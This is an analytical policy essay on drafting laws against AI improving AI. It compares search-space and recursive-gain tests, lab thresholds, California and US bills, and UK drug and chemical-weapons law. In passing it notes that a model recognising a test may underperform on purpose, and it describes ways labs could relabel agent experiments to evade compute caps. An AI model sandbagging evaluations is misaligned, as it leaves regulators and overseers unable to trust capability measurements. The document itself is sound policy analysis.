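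The published system with the most open search in 2026 is probably the one in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* The company placed an agent inside a network's training run, where it could change the data, the objective, the update rule and the architecture. The agent read the network's internal state, worked out what the network was failing to learn, and wrote small programs that it inserted as new layers. It also built its own measuring instruments, but people set the goal and the rules.

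One test used classical algorithms, such as sorting, on inputs of various sizes. An ordinary network handled the sizes it had trained on but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The agent's layers raised accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another test, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and worked on itself, and its score on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. doubleAI describes these results as early and some of the layers as "alien". One of those layers computes corrections to the network's internal state while the network is producing an answer. An engineer writing a menu of options for the search would probably not have included it.

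Leading laboratories may have something stronger. Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. Google hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control or what they may change.

Under the sample clause, Zoph and Le's search is legal and everything from AlphaEvolve onward is banned. Only AutoML-Zero is in doubt, so the clause classifies these systems better than the word "major" or a fixed interval between approvals would. But these researchers were describing their work openly and had no ban to avoid.

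### "Very algorithmically rich spaces"

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested a similar test in an online discussion of a proposed international agreement to restrict AI research. One of several boundaries Benson-Tilsen offered was "no running searches over very algorithmically rich spaces". The same suggestion would forbid "strongly enriching or speeding up existing searches". Benson-Tilsen labeled the whole set "bad ideas to spur better ideas from others". One of the agreement's authors replied that they had no good answers yet on the details, and called the ideas a reasonable first pass.

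"Algorithmically rich" is a better criterion than size because it describes what the options can do. The twenty learning rates are numerous but not algorithmically rich. However, a set of options can be algorithmically rich in ways a drafter wouldn't think to check.

One such place is a list of numbers. In AutoML-Zero, each instruction consists of an operation and the memory addresses it reads from and writes to. If the operations are numbered from 1 to 65, an instruction with two inputs and one output becomes four whole numbers, and a program of 20 instructions becomes 80 settings, each with a short list of permitted values. An engineer could enter these settings in an ordinary tuning tool and accurately describe the work as hyperparameter tuning. Real and colleagues mention earlier research that went further and produced optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters, in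 the form of plain coefficients.

A drafter can answer this by judging each option by what it makes the computer do, regardless of how the engineer writes it down. The 80 numbers then count as a program because other software runs them as one. Unfortunately, the same principle also covers training, which is a search for numbers that make a computer carry out procedures, as ControlAI's phrase "found systems" implies. Read literally, a ban on searching algorithmically rich spaces therefore forbids training any language model.

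That may not be a problem for Benson-Tilsen's purpose, because the agreement under discussion would prohibit large-scale training anyway. But a ban that applies only to AI improving AI has to leave training legal. It could exempt the use of a fixed algorithm to adjust a fixed network's parameters, but this exemption would become outdated like any other that is based on a technique. It would also leave activity (C) legal. A language model that writes worked solutions for its successor never writes a training algorithm, yet its successor may learn new procedures from them.

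A rich menu can also hide an open search, because the sample clause allows any options that people have laid down. Even a very short menu can be rich. A NAND gate is an electronic component that outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, and engineers can build any digital logic from copies of this one gate if they may connect as many as they need. A menu with a single item can therefore be as rich as a programming language. In (B), the rule that there are 20 positions and six complete blocks to put in them limits the search much more than the shortness of the list does.

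A laboratory could also have a language model write 10,000 new blocks, have an engineer approve the list in a day, and then start a closed search over them. To prevent this, the clause would have to require that people wrote the options or at least understood them, and requiring only understanding would bring back the problem of nominal approval.

Even a genuinely narrow search may matter more than an open one. Zoph and Le's search over a closed menu produced a record, while AutoML-Zero's search over an open space produced an improvement over a small network that nobody would have used in a product. Tuning the data mixture is also a narrow search with potentially large effects. AlphaEvolve sped up matrix multiplication by finding a better way to divide up the calculation, and a search over a well-chosen menu of divisions might have found it without breaking the ban.

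Agents can leave most of an open search space unused. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives coding agents ten research codebases and four hours on a graphics chip to improve the training algorithm. The agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably, and their results depend heavily on how much reasoning they are allowed. According to Huxiu, most agents leave the core learning algorithm unchanged. A ban based on how open the search is would forbid all of these attempts, including the many that achieve nothing.

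Benson-Tilsen's wording about speeding up existing searches would cover some of what the richness criterion misses. Training is a search, so any change that makes it much faster would be illegal, whether it came from an open search or a menu. The wording could also prohibit an engineer from writing a faster way to load data, even with no AI involved. "Strongly" would need a threshold, which makes this half of the suggestion a gain test.

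### Inspecting the space before the run

A defender of the search test can concede most of this and still rightly reply that a regulator can examine a search space before the search starts, but can't examine the results until afterward. For (B), the engineers hand over a file listing six blocks and 20 positions, which an inspector can read quickly. Nobody could have predicted from AutoML-Zero's list of 65 operations that the search would reach 84.06%. Engineers can also check the space in advance, whereas ControlAI's definition of superintelligence by its effects gives them little to check.

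For agents, the inspector can ask which files the system may write to and whether anything executes what it writes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the answer to the first question would be the agent's own code, but not the archive or the language model. The laboratory can also enforce the limit automatically, for instance by making the tuning tool reject any value outside the declared range. Disguised programs are harder to spot, but somebody who has turned a program into 80 settings also needs software to run them, and the inspector can insist on reading that software.

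Inspection is less useful than it sounds, partly because people often don't know what they want to search until they have begun. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions. If every revision needed a new inspection, the delay could be longer than the research. A regulator could instead ask to see only revisions that let the system write something new.

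Some systems also change the search space during the run. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) let an agent watch a training run and rewrite the optimizer's source code as it proceeds. Where nobody had tuned a recipe for the task, the agent matched or beat the best standard recipe. When training begins, an inspector can't evaluate the update rule that will be in use halfway through, because it doesn't exist yet. The inspector can see that the agent is able to rewrite the rule, which is enough to enforce a ban but not enough for a license that depends on what the agent will write.

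Whether a model may write training code is the clearest criterion for an inspector, but also the most disruptive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so enforcing that criterion would halt much of the company's engineering, along with the harmless coding assistant in (D). The word "search" may exclude (D) from the ban, because the assistant makes a proposal and a person judges it, whereas a search scores many candidates automatically and keeps the best. But coding agents usually test and revise their code before showing it to anyone, so an inspector who looked closely would find a small search inside (D) as well. A drafter could exempt code that a person checks line by line before using it, but an inspector cannot tell from the search space whether the person really checks.

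## Defining the ban by recursive gain

The threshold that Benson-Tilsen's word "strongly" lacks is the core of a gain test, which forbids conduct that raises AI capability, or the speed of further improvement, beyond a stated amount. A clause of this type might read:

> No person may use AI systems to improve AI systems if the improvements together make the developer's best model more than 50% more capable within six months.

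Defining the ban by recursive gain directly addresses what many supporters of a ban fear. A laboratory would gain nothing by labelling an agent's work "architecture search", or by having somebody click "approve", because neither changes how much the model improves. The overnight tuning run in (A) would normally be legal without an exemption, since a slightly better learning rate rarely improves a model much.

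The clause also relies on measuring capability, which has no agreed unit. Even with a perfect unit, a single percentage would be little help in predicting whether the gains from a loop will shrink or accelerate.

### Ten rounds of improvement

Suppose that each round of a loop produces a more capable model, which then carries out the next round. The first round adds a gain g, and every later gain is r times the one before it. After n rounds, capability has grown by a factor of

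$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \left(1 + g\, r^{\,k-1}\right)$$

The number r is the strength of the feedback. If r is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them. With a first gain of 10%, three values of r lead to very different results:

| Each gain compared with the last | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
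| Half as large (r = 0.5) | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Equal (r = 1) | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 1.2 times as large (r = 1.2) | 1.10 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 9.53 |

The first loop levels off near 1.21 times the starting capability. The second grows exponentially, and the third grows faster than that. But after one round all three look the same, and after three rounds the second and third differ by only about 6%.

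A limit on the gain per round would catch only some of this growth. A 15% limit would catch the third loop in round four, when it gains about 17%, but would never catch the second, which passes 9.5 times its starting capability in round 24. A 50% limit on the total gain would stop both loops by round five without affecting the first. But human researchers who improved their models by 10% a quarter without help from AI would also pass 50% in the fifth quarter, so the law would need a way to distinguish their contribution from the AI's.

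### A measure, a baseline and a period

The size of a gain can depend heavily on how it is measured. If an image classifier's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, it is about 1% more accurate and makes half as many mistakes. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one piece of code shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Both figures in each example are correct, and a laboratory near the legal limit would naturally report the smaller one.

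AI researchers often use a unit called effective compute, which is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Researchers can therefore measure gains from better algorithms and more chips in the same unit. The unit works poorly for new abilities, because nobody knows how much computing power an old method would have needed to do something it never did at any scale.

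The baseline matters just as much. If the law compares each model with its predecessor, a developer can add 9% at a time under a 10% limit and more than double capability in ten rounds. If it compares every model with the best model of 2026, progress made by people alone will eventually exceed the limit. A third option is to compare a laboratory's progress with what it would have achieved without AI, which is closest to the aim of the ban, but nobody can observe what it would have achieved.

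Finally, the law needs to measure gains over a fixed period of calendar time, because rounds can get shorter. If every round of a loop gains 10%, the first takes ten weeks, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, then the tenth round takes about nine days. A regulator who looks only at gains per round will see a steady 10%, although the gain per week is by then more than seven times what it was at the start. Measuring over a long period can hide such a burst at its end, and measuring over a short one can make a single ordinary release look like runaway improvement, so a drafter may want both monthly and yearly limits.

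### How strong the feedback is now

Evidence on the value of r in real laboratories is mostly indirect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed it in August 2026 for a report on automated AI research. One method is to give models software tasks and record how long the same tasks take people. The length of task that models can handle has doubled roughly every seven months, which is a little more than tripling each year.

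A steady doubling looks like the second row of the table, with r equal to 1, but the pattern doesn't identify the cause. Laboratories have also been buying more chips and hiring more people, which could produce the same curve without any feedback from AI.

A change in the trend would be better evidence, but the measurements conflict. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models started a steeper trendline. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, saw no recent speedup as of August, according to IFP. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year supports Anthropic's finding. However, that estimate covers one company and only well-specified tasks, while Epoch's result is about AI capabilities in general, so the findings may be compatible. If a court had been asked in August whether Anthropic had exceeded a limit on gain,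 it would have heard conflicting expert testimony.

Forecasts of automation don't settle the question either, because they estimate how much work AI will do, while r depends on how much that work speeds up the next round. METR used a simple model of current trends to estimate that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only sustain the present trend. Laboratories may run short of data, or progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, may not carry over to messier work.

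### The thresholds laboratories set for themselves

The leading laboratories have already written something like gain tests into their voluntary safety frameworks. They revise these documents often, but three companies worded the same concern very differently in their 2025 versions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. A higher threshold applied if AI could compress two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. Progress was measured in effective compute, which Anthropic estimated had grown about 35-fold per year, so the higher threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase within a year.

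OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached the upper level if it was a research agent better than any human scientist, or if it could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred more loosely to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates, and set a separate threshold for automating the work of a whole research team.

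| Threshold for speed | Measure | Baseline | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effective compute | Average for 2018 to 2024 | One year |
| OpenAI | Time to produce a new model generation | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of AI progress | "Historical rates" | None given |

A laboratory that progressed three times as fast as it used to would probably have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. METR's finding of a doubling doesn't show that Anthropic has reached its own threshold, even though both involve a factor of two, because METR used a different measure and compared 2026 with 2025.

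These thresholds were triggers for safeguards, not prohibitions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of systems it could not operate safely, and a similar 2023 commitment by Anthropic. Sanders's office complains that no company has taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments. A statute could make the thresholds binding, but only Anthropic's and OpenAI's are specific enough for a court to apply. The court would still have to decide what counts as a new generation of models, and it would depend on numbers that the company itself produces.

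### California's cap on computing power

State senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced in California on December 7, 2026, avoids part of this problem by limiting the inputs to the loop. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories may spend on recursive self-improvement. Laboratories would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

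Laboratories would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, and independent evaluators would verify them, White explains in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the reports' three headings as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.

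News reports differ on whether the cap would apply from the start. Data Governance Signal describes a cap on computing for more capable systems and, separately, a power for the office to set limits after making findings and considering less burdensome options. Focal News reports that the office could step in if it found that AI progress was speeding up enough to put security or developers' control of their own models at risk. This would be a gain test with no numerical threshold. Becker also said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, without naming them, so somebody would have to measure speed to decide who must comply.

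Computing power is sensible to limit because an inspector can count chips and hours during the work. Keep the Future Human, a campaign site that favors hard limits on AI, calls computing power "much, much easier to control" than the capabilities of complex software, and proposes capping the computation that goes into a neural network. Becker's cap is harder to apply because it depends on what the chips are doing.

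Imagine a laboratory that uses a million chip-hours a month. Half of them serve customers, 100,000 go to safety work and 400,000 to research and development. The research share consists of 20,000 hours for running AI agents, 80,000 for experiments that the agents launch, 40,000 for having models write training data, 60,000 for tuning sweeps and 200,000 for the main training run of the next model. The share that counts as recursive self-improvement could then be almost anything:

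| What the cap counts | Chip-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 20,000 | 2% |
| Also the experiments they launch | 100,000 | 10% |
| Also training data written by models | 140,000 | 14% |
| Also tuning sweeps | 200,000 | 20% |
| Also the main training run | 400,000 | 40% |

Under a cap of 15%, the laboratory complies by the first three counts and breaks the law by the last two. Leaving out the agents' experiments would make the cap nearly meaningless, because running an experiment takes many more chips than devising it. Counting the main training run would be defensible if agents designed the training recipe, but the cap would then limit the size of the models the laboratory can train.

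Tuning sweeps are a difficult case for the cap. If the cap excludes them, a laboratory has a reason to describe its agents' experiments as tuning, and the term "hyperparameter" is loose enough to allow it. If the cap includes them, a harmless search for a good learning rate may use up hours that would otherwise go to research, and an engineer might have to cancel a permitted sweep because the agents had already used that month's allowance. A drafter could count a sweep only if an AI agent chose what to vary. That would exempt (A), where the engineer chose, but regulators would again have to ask what a human decided, when the rule was supposed to require only measuring usage.

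The laboratory could also lower its total research share without doing less research. Adding 500,000 chip-hours for customers would cut the share from 40% to about 27%. It could also sell access to a friendly startup that uses the agents for AI research, and report the hours as serving customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, SB 27, notes that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon has mixed feelings about it and worries about caps set as a fraction of computing power. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it poorly or too aggressively.

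A fixed share of computing also doesn't produce a fixed gain. If agents find an algorithm that needs half as much computing, the same allowance supports twice as much work. Anthropic's agents closed nearly all of the gap in their safety project with about $18,000 of computing, too little for a cap on a large laboratory to prevent. The quarterly review could tighten the cap as efficiency improves, but the regulator would still need to measure those gains.

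The waiting period may be the better-designed half of the proposal. If a laboratory must wait three months before a new model can help build the next one, it can complete at most four rounds a year. With a first gain of 10%, this limits the yearly total to about 1.46 times the starting level if gains are equal, and 1.65 times if each gain is 1.2 times the last. Nobody has to measure r or classify chip-hours. The delay also does not affect ordinary tuning, as long as the bill's definition of a new model excludes the small statistical model inside a search program. However, it does not limit how much a laboratory gains in one round, and the older models may keep working on research while the new one waits.

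According to Mowshowitz, the office might go further and impose speed limits, or even absolute limits, on advances in capability. Those would be full gain tests, and officials would choose the measure and the baseline.

### Where the measurements could come from

Congress has before it a bill that would collect some of the numbers without limiting anything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August, would change the terms on which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models before release. NIST could sign a testing agreement with a developer only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model. The bill gives examples of what NIST could ask for:

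- any metric of such use that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much AI was used without human review
- a description of the method behind that estimate

NIST would also have to test whether the model can carry out AI research autonomously. Rep. George Whitesides said that "Washington is essentially flying blind on how fast this handoff is happening", according to his office.

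The third item is more useful than it looks, because if two laboratories both report "30% without review", one may have counted lines of code and the other hours of work. But the bill lets each developer keep its own metrics, or none. It also applies only to developers that want a testing agreement. If a developer refused the terms, NIST could not sign an agreement with it, and would know less about its model than under the present arrangement. The bill would also mostly measure how much work AI does, which is only a first step toward knowing how much faster that work makes AI improve.

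IFP recommends collecting information that comes closer. It would like companies to publish how quickly their models improve and how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms, better data and more computing, all measured in effective compute. It also asks for the ratio of computing used for experiments AI designed to computing used for those people designed, which is nearly the figure Becker's cap requires. Another metric is the gap between a laboratory's internal models and the ones it sells. An outsider who tests only public models will miss any gain the laboratory keeps to itself.

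The think tank would keep these disclosures voluntary, however, and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documents setting out how models should behave. It argues that rivals already know most of the general technical facts and that public interest in the rest outweighs commercial secrecy. That is a good argument for publication, but it doesn't explain why a laboratory would volunteer a number that could later bring it under a ban. Becker's mandatory monthly reports, with outside verification, seem more realistic for a law that depends on the data.

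IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI, to write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments to an agreed response when a threshold is reached. The center would get at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside laboratories. Crossing a threshold would prompt the government to consider steering researchers and chips toward safety work or toward spreading existing AI more widely, but it would not make research illegal. IFP thinks present levels of automation justify planning for this step but not taking it. It also points out that progress could be slow enough to avoid daily or weekly leaps in hacking ability like the one Claude Mythos brought, and still be much faster than today's.

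The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, a bill that IFP describes, uses gain as a trigger for reporting. Developers would have to tell the government about an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The bill doesn't quantify "materially", but vagueness does less damage when the consequence is a reporting duty rather than a prison sentence. The words "when unprompted" are more worrying. The agent in (E) speeds up training because an engineer asked it to, so its developer might have nothing to report.

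### The objection that gains are known too late

A developer can't know exactly how much an experiment will improve a model before running it. If the law forbids gains above 50%, the violation occurs only once the more capable model exists. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* raises this objection to proposals that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that such a definition is legally insufficient because regulation has to act before the harm. Vague wording is tolerable for ordinary crimes because a court's mistakes there don't end civilization. The likely alternative, fines imposed afterward like those in the EU's AI Act, would encourage companies to satisfy the letter of the rule and treat fines as a cost.

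The lawyer would instead set crisp thresholds for dangerous precursors, as nuclear treaties do, and impose strict liability, making a company responsible for crossing a threshold even if it did so without intent or carelessness. Nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. They can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, but no one can measure an AI gain until the experiment is over. Strict liability for gains could also punish a team for an unexpectedly good idea, which is hard to defend if the penalty is prison.

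The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 as forthcoming legislation, is open to the same objection. A summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of AI system. The first shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

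Both definitions depend on the level a system has reached, not on how quickly it got there. They would allow a loop that makes a weak model five times as capable in a month, but make it a crime to build a superhuman system slowly and by hand. Sanders and Casar also add a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, and that pause would presumably stop the loop in the meantime.

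The first half of the definition may also be too broad, and the second half too hard to prove in time. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, a prosecutor could argue that the model already matched people "across a broad range" of tasks, so the first half may ban existing products. The second half, like ControlAI's definition by effects, may be impossible to prove until the system has tried to do something terrible. The bill's new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the bill does allow for the possibility that one might exist before anybody applies the law to it.

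A gain test is less exposed to the objection than either definition, because a gain of 50% is not a catastrophe. The regulator can measure one round and stop the next. How well this works depends on how long the measurement takes. If the limit is a total gain of 50%, the loop with r = 1.2 exceeds it in round four, at about 1.65 times its starting capability. If the results arrive two rounds later, capability has already reached 2.5 times its starting level. If they take six rounds, it has reached 9.5 times, and the laboratory's researchers may no longer understand the system they are supposed to stop.

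### Forecasts and staged tests

Defenders of a gain test can reply that a ban could apply before the gain occurs, based on a forecast. Anthropic's 2025 threshold counted a projected speedup as well as an observed one. OpenAI's version also combined an early sign, an agent that outperforms human scientists, with later evidence of faster model generations. A statute could require a developer to predict the gain before each round and forbid the round if the prediction exceeds the limit.

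Developers already do this to some extent. Before an expensive training run, they usually train several small models, see how the loss falls as computing power increases, and extend the curve. These forecasts can be accurate for the loss but tend to be less accurate for particular abilities. In a loop, small errors in r also compound. Suppose a developer measures gains of 10% and then 12%, each accurate to within one percentage point. The central estimate of r is 1.2, which gives 9.5 times the starting capability after ten rounds. But the true gains could have been 11% and 11%, which would give about 2.8 times, or 9% and 13%, which would give about 150 times.

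Because the range runs from 2.8 to 150, the result of the legal test depends mainly on who bears the burden of proof. Almost every loop may continue if the regulator must prove that the limit will be broken, but almost none may if the developer must prove that it won't be. More rounds would narrow the range, but each one is also a step in the process that the law is meant to control.

Staged tests deal with this better than long-range forecasts. The developer first runs the loop on a small model, with a fixed amount of computing and no connection to the systems that train its products. The developer may run one round at the next size up only after an evaluator has measured the result. The rule has to predict only one round ahead, so errors in r have less chance to compound. In the example, the next gain would be between 11% and about 19%, which is narrow enough for a regulator to use.

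Small tests can overestimate or underestimate gains. Claude's 52-fold speedup on a small training program doesn't carry over to real training runs, so a rule that relied on it would stop harmless work. An improvement that does nothing for a small model may greatly help a large one. A model that recognizes a test may also perform worse than it could. Evaluators can reduce these errors by testing at several sizes and leaving a margin below the legal limit, but the margin again makes the rule stricter for harmless research.

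Testing every automated improvement in this way would create too much paperwork for a regulator, since engineers start tuning runs all the time. The law would need a floor below which no forecast or test is necessary, and computing power is the obvious unit. A floor of $1,000 of computing per project would exempt many small tuning runs and still cover a project like Anthropic's safety experiment. It would also cover a large sweep over only the learning rate and the batch size, for which the forecast would be a formality. An agent that rewrites a learning algorithm on a single chip could stay under the floor, and its discovery might raise capability only later, when a person copies the code into the main training run. The law would therefore have to require a new test before anyone used the discovery at scale, whether a person or an AI had found it.

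## How functional definitions have aged in other laws

Tests of autonomy, search or gain in AI research exist mainly in drafts and company policies, so there is little experience of how well they work over time. Lawmakers have used functional definitions against other hazards for much longer. Three cases are useful comparisons: a British drug ban based on a substance's effect, a treaty that defines chemical weapons by purpose, and American rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

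### A drug ban defined by effect

Britain's older drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, lists the substances it controls. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), the Court of Appeal explained why Parliament wanted a different approach to "legal highs", new drugs that mimicked illegal ones. Adding a substance to the list was cumbersome, and producers could stay ahead by slightly changing a drug's chemistry.

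The UK's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* bans the production and supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". A schedule exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, ordinary food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*. Without these exemptions, the ban would cover alcohol and caffeine. The Act combines a functional ban with a closed list of exceptions, so a harmless new stimulant would be illegal to sell as a drug until ministers and Parliament added it to the schedule.

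Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) pointed out that the Act's definition of a psychoactive substance probably covers flowers and incense, though nobody expected a prosecution. The definition is very broad, and florists are safe mostly because of a separate requirement. A supplier commits an offense only if they know, or recklessly ignore, that somebody is likely to consume the substance for its psychoactive effects.

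That requirement also encourages misleading labels. Sellers of poppers, liquids whose vapor gives a short high and relaxes muscles, call them room deodorizers or leather cleaners, often with the warning "not for inhalation". According to *Alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)*, a report by Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, such labels may lead users to swallow the liquid, which is much more dangerous than inhaling it. A laboratory that called an agent's work "tuning" to stay within the law might also mislead its own safety staff about what the agent was doing.

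### Poppers and laughing gas

Poppers (alkyl nitrites) also exposed a gap in the definition. While the bill was going through Parliament, the government believed that the definition covered them, but ten weeks before the ban took effect, the ACMD (2016) concluded that it didn't. The ACMD read the definition as requiring a direct action on the brain, although it acknowledged that the text was "not explicit" about this. Poppers act indirectly, by widening blood vessels, and the brain perceives the increased blood flow as a rush.

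The government agreed within a week. Karen Bradley, the responsible minister, wrote in her letter *Psychoactive Substances Act and the alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)* (2016) that poppers had "unique indirect effects" and that she expected no consequences for other drugs. She also ended a review of whether to exempt poppers by name, because only a substance that meets the definition can be exempt.

Then the courts considered nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. In a note on the *Chapman* case, the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) reported that the judges saw no distinction in the law between direct and indirect effects. *A Highlight of Recent Drugs Case Law* (2018), from the chambers 25 Bedford Row, noted that these remarks weren't binding. The Court of Appeal settled the question later in 2018, when it held in *R v Rochester* that indirect effects count, so supplying poppers for a high was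 apparently illegal after all.

In May 2024 the ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) recommended exempting alkyl nitrites, or poppers, from the 2016 law by name, mainly so that people who supply them to prevent injury during anal sex would not risk prosecution. The council knew of no prosecutions for poppers under the law. *Poppers, the Politics of Exemption and the Characteristics of Poppers Users*, by Measham, McCormack and colleagues, reports that their legal status remained ambiguous.

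Over those eight years, people changed their interpretation of "by stimulating or depressing", while the definition and the drug's effect stayed the same. Exempting the drug by name in 2016 would have avoided the trouble. A ban on "improving" AI could raise the same problem over indirect help, such as the faster data loading in (D), so the drafter should specify whether such help counts.

Nitrous oxide caused a second dispute because it is also an anesthetic, and the law exempts medicines. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reported that judges dismissed two prosecutions in August 2017 because the gas might be exempt. In *Chapman*, the Court of Appeal rejected that argument for canisters that manufacturers had made for whipping cream and dealers meant to sell for recreational use. But it accepted that two chemically identical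 products could have different legal statuses. One defendant had 408 canisters in his car and 13,800 in storage, and said that most were for his catering business. The prosecution had to disprove this, which it could not do with a laboratory test of the gas.

The government later moved nitrous oxide to the older list. According to *Nitrous oxide ban guidance*, the gas became a Class C drug on November 8, 2023, which made possessing it for inhaling an offense. *Nitrous oxide to be illegal from November* put the maximum sentence for dealers at 14 years, twice the maximum under the 2016 law. The 2016 law's broad definition had covered the gas throughout, but ministers wanted a general offense of possession, which that law lacked.

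### What the drug ban achieved

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the ban:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 who used a new psychoactive substance in the past year | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| The same, aged 16 to 24 | 2.6% (2015/16) | 1.2% (2016/17) |
| People aged 16 to 59 who used nitrous oxide in the past year | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.4% (2016/17) |
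| Substances newly identified in the UK | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |
| Different new psychoactive substances in samples sent to a Welsh testing project | 128 (12 months before) | 73 (12 months after) |

Open sales largely ended. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and another 31 shops that had closed. They made 492 arrests in the first six months, and prosecutors had brought about 270 cases by the time of the Home Office's review. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use stayed high among prisoners and homeless people. The Home Office concluded that the ban had achieved most of its main aims, though without a comparison group it couldn't prove that the ban was the cause. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) interpreted the same review as an admission of extensive failure.

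The aim most relevant to a drafter was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which producers invented a new drug whenever Parliament banned an old one. The definition covered each new drug immediately, without amendment, but new drugs kept appearing. The numbers are small, and the sampling changed from year to year. Still, the Home Office plausibly suggests that producers wanted to avoid the heavier penalties of the 1971 law, and that they also sell to countries that use lists. A national ban on AI improving AI would leave laboratories with similar reasons to develop new methods, especially if they could use them abroad.

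A definition by effect also creates work for whoever has to prove the effect. The Home Office's laboratory tested compounds on cells and supplied expert statements for trials. Police had to commission these tests for any new compound before deciding whether to prosecute. Over time, the results form an unofficial list of substances with proven effects, while the definition can still be applied to new ones. Parliament also moved many of the worst drugs to the 1971 list, including 29 in June 2017. A ban on AI improving AI could similarly set moderate penalties under a broad definition and heavier ones for a few named practices.

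The exemption for research would be harder to copy. Scientists may work with psychoactive substances if an ethics review body has approved the project, and the Home Office found no evidence that the ban had hampered them. Such an exemption is easy to allow in a law that targets a retail trade, but a ban on AI improving AI targets research, so a general research exemption would leave almost nothing illegal.

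### Chemical weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as quoted by the European project ASSET. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The type and quantity of a chemical must also be consistent with its owner's claimed purpose. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with chlorine has made chemical weapons.

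The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules identify chemicals for verification measures, according to the treaty text published by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, says negotiators chose the chemicals by toxicity, past use in war and commercial usefulness. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules, so using chlorine as a weapon is illegal even though none of the schedules lists it.

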